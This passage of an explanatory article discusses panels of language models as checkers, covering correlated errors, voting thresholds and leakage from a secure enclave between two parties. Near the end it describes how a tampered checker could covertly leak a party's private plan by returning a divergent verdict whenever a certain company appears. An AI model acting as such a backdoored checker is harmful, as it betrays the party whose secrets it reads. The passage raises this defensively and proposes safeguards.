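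Larger panels have similar trouble. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a panel failed together on 3.3% of questions. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only 0.11%, so pairwise measurements can badly underestimate how often all the models fail at once.

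Asking one model several times helps less than asking different models, though using models from different families adds only a small advantage. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), adding a checker from Google's Gemma family to a system built on Alibaba's Qwen models did not reduce the errors they shared. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies.

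A weaker model may be a more independent checker than a second strong one. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the correlation between the errors of strong and weak models was only 0.07. But weak models also make more mistakes. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong models from different companies.

### How many models should have to agree

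Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculated what remains of the error rate when the number of voters grows without limit. In their model, each voter's judgement combines a shared influence with one of its own, and *r* measures how much is shared. If each voter is right with probability *a*, the majority's error rate approaches

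Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*a*) / √*r*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review, and found an average *r* of about 0.6 between open models of different families. For voters who are right 95% of the time, this gives an error rate of about 1.7% that no number of additional models can remove.

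The parties can still choose which kind of mistake to avoid. A regulator may consider clearing a careless firm much worse than investigating a careful one, and could require every model to approve before the firm passes. The firm would prefer a simple majority. Li and Hai found that choosing the threshold according to the cost of each mistake reduced the total cost by about 13% compared with a majority vote. Also accounting for the correlations brought the reduction to about 16%.

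Strict rules are not always as safe as they look, because unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote if the models tend to be fooled by the same bad cases. Alice and Bob can check for this by testing the models on invented pairs of plans with agreed verdicts and counting how often the models fail together, not just how often each one fails. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples.

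### More models reading the secrets

Each additional checker also reads the private files. If Alice's and Bob's checkers both run inside the enclave and ordinary code releases only "yes", "no" or "no verdict", the released answer can leak at most 1.58 bits, however many models took part. Releasing three models' separate yes-or-no votes would raise that limit to 3 bits.

Within that limit, a checker that Bob has tampered with can still send him information. It could return a different verdict from the other model whenever Alice's plan mentions a particular company. Bob would then see "no verdict" and learn that the plan mentions that company. Requiring both models to agree protects Alice against a false verdict from Bob's model, but it also gives that model access to her plan. She is safer if the parties choose both checkers together, or if each side picks from a list that the other has approved.

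Running a checker outside the enclave would be worse. The most capable models usually run on their developers' own servers, so both plans would go to another company, and the parties would have to trust its promise to delete them.

A checker that looks only for leaks needs just one party's plan, whereas the models that judge whether the two plans compete have to read both. To check whether a written explanation reveals anything from Alice's plan, her checker needs only that plan and the explanation. It can run in its own compartment of the enclave, with no power except to block the text, and Bob can have a checker of his own.
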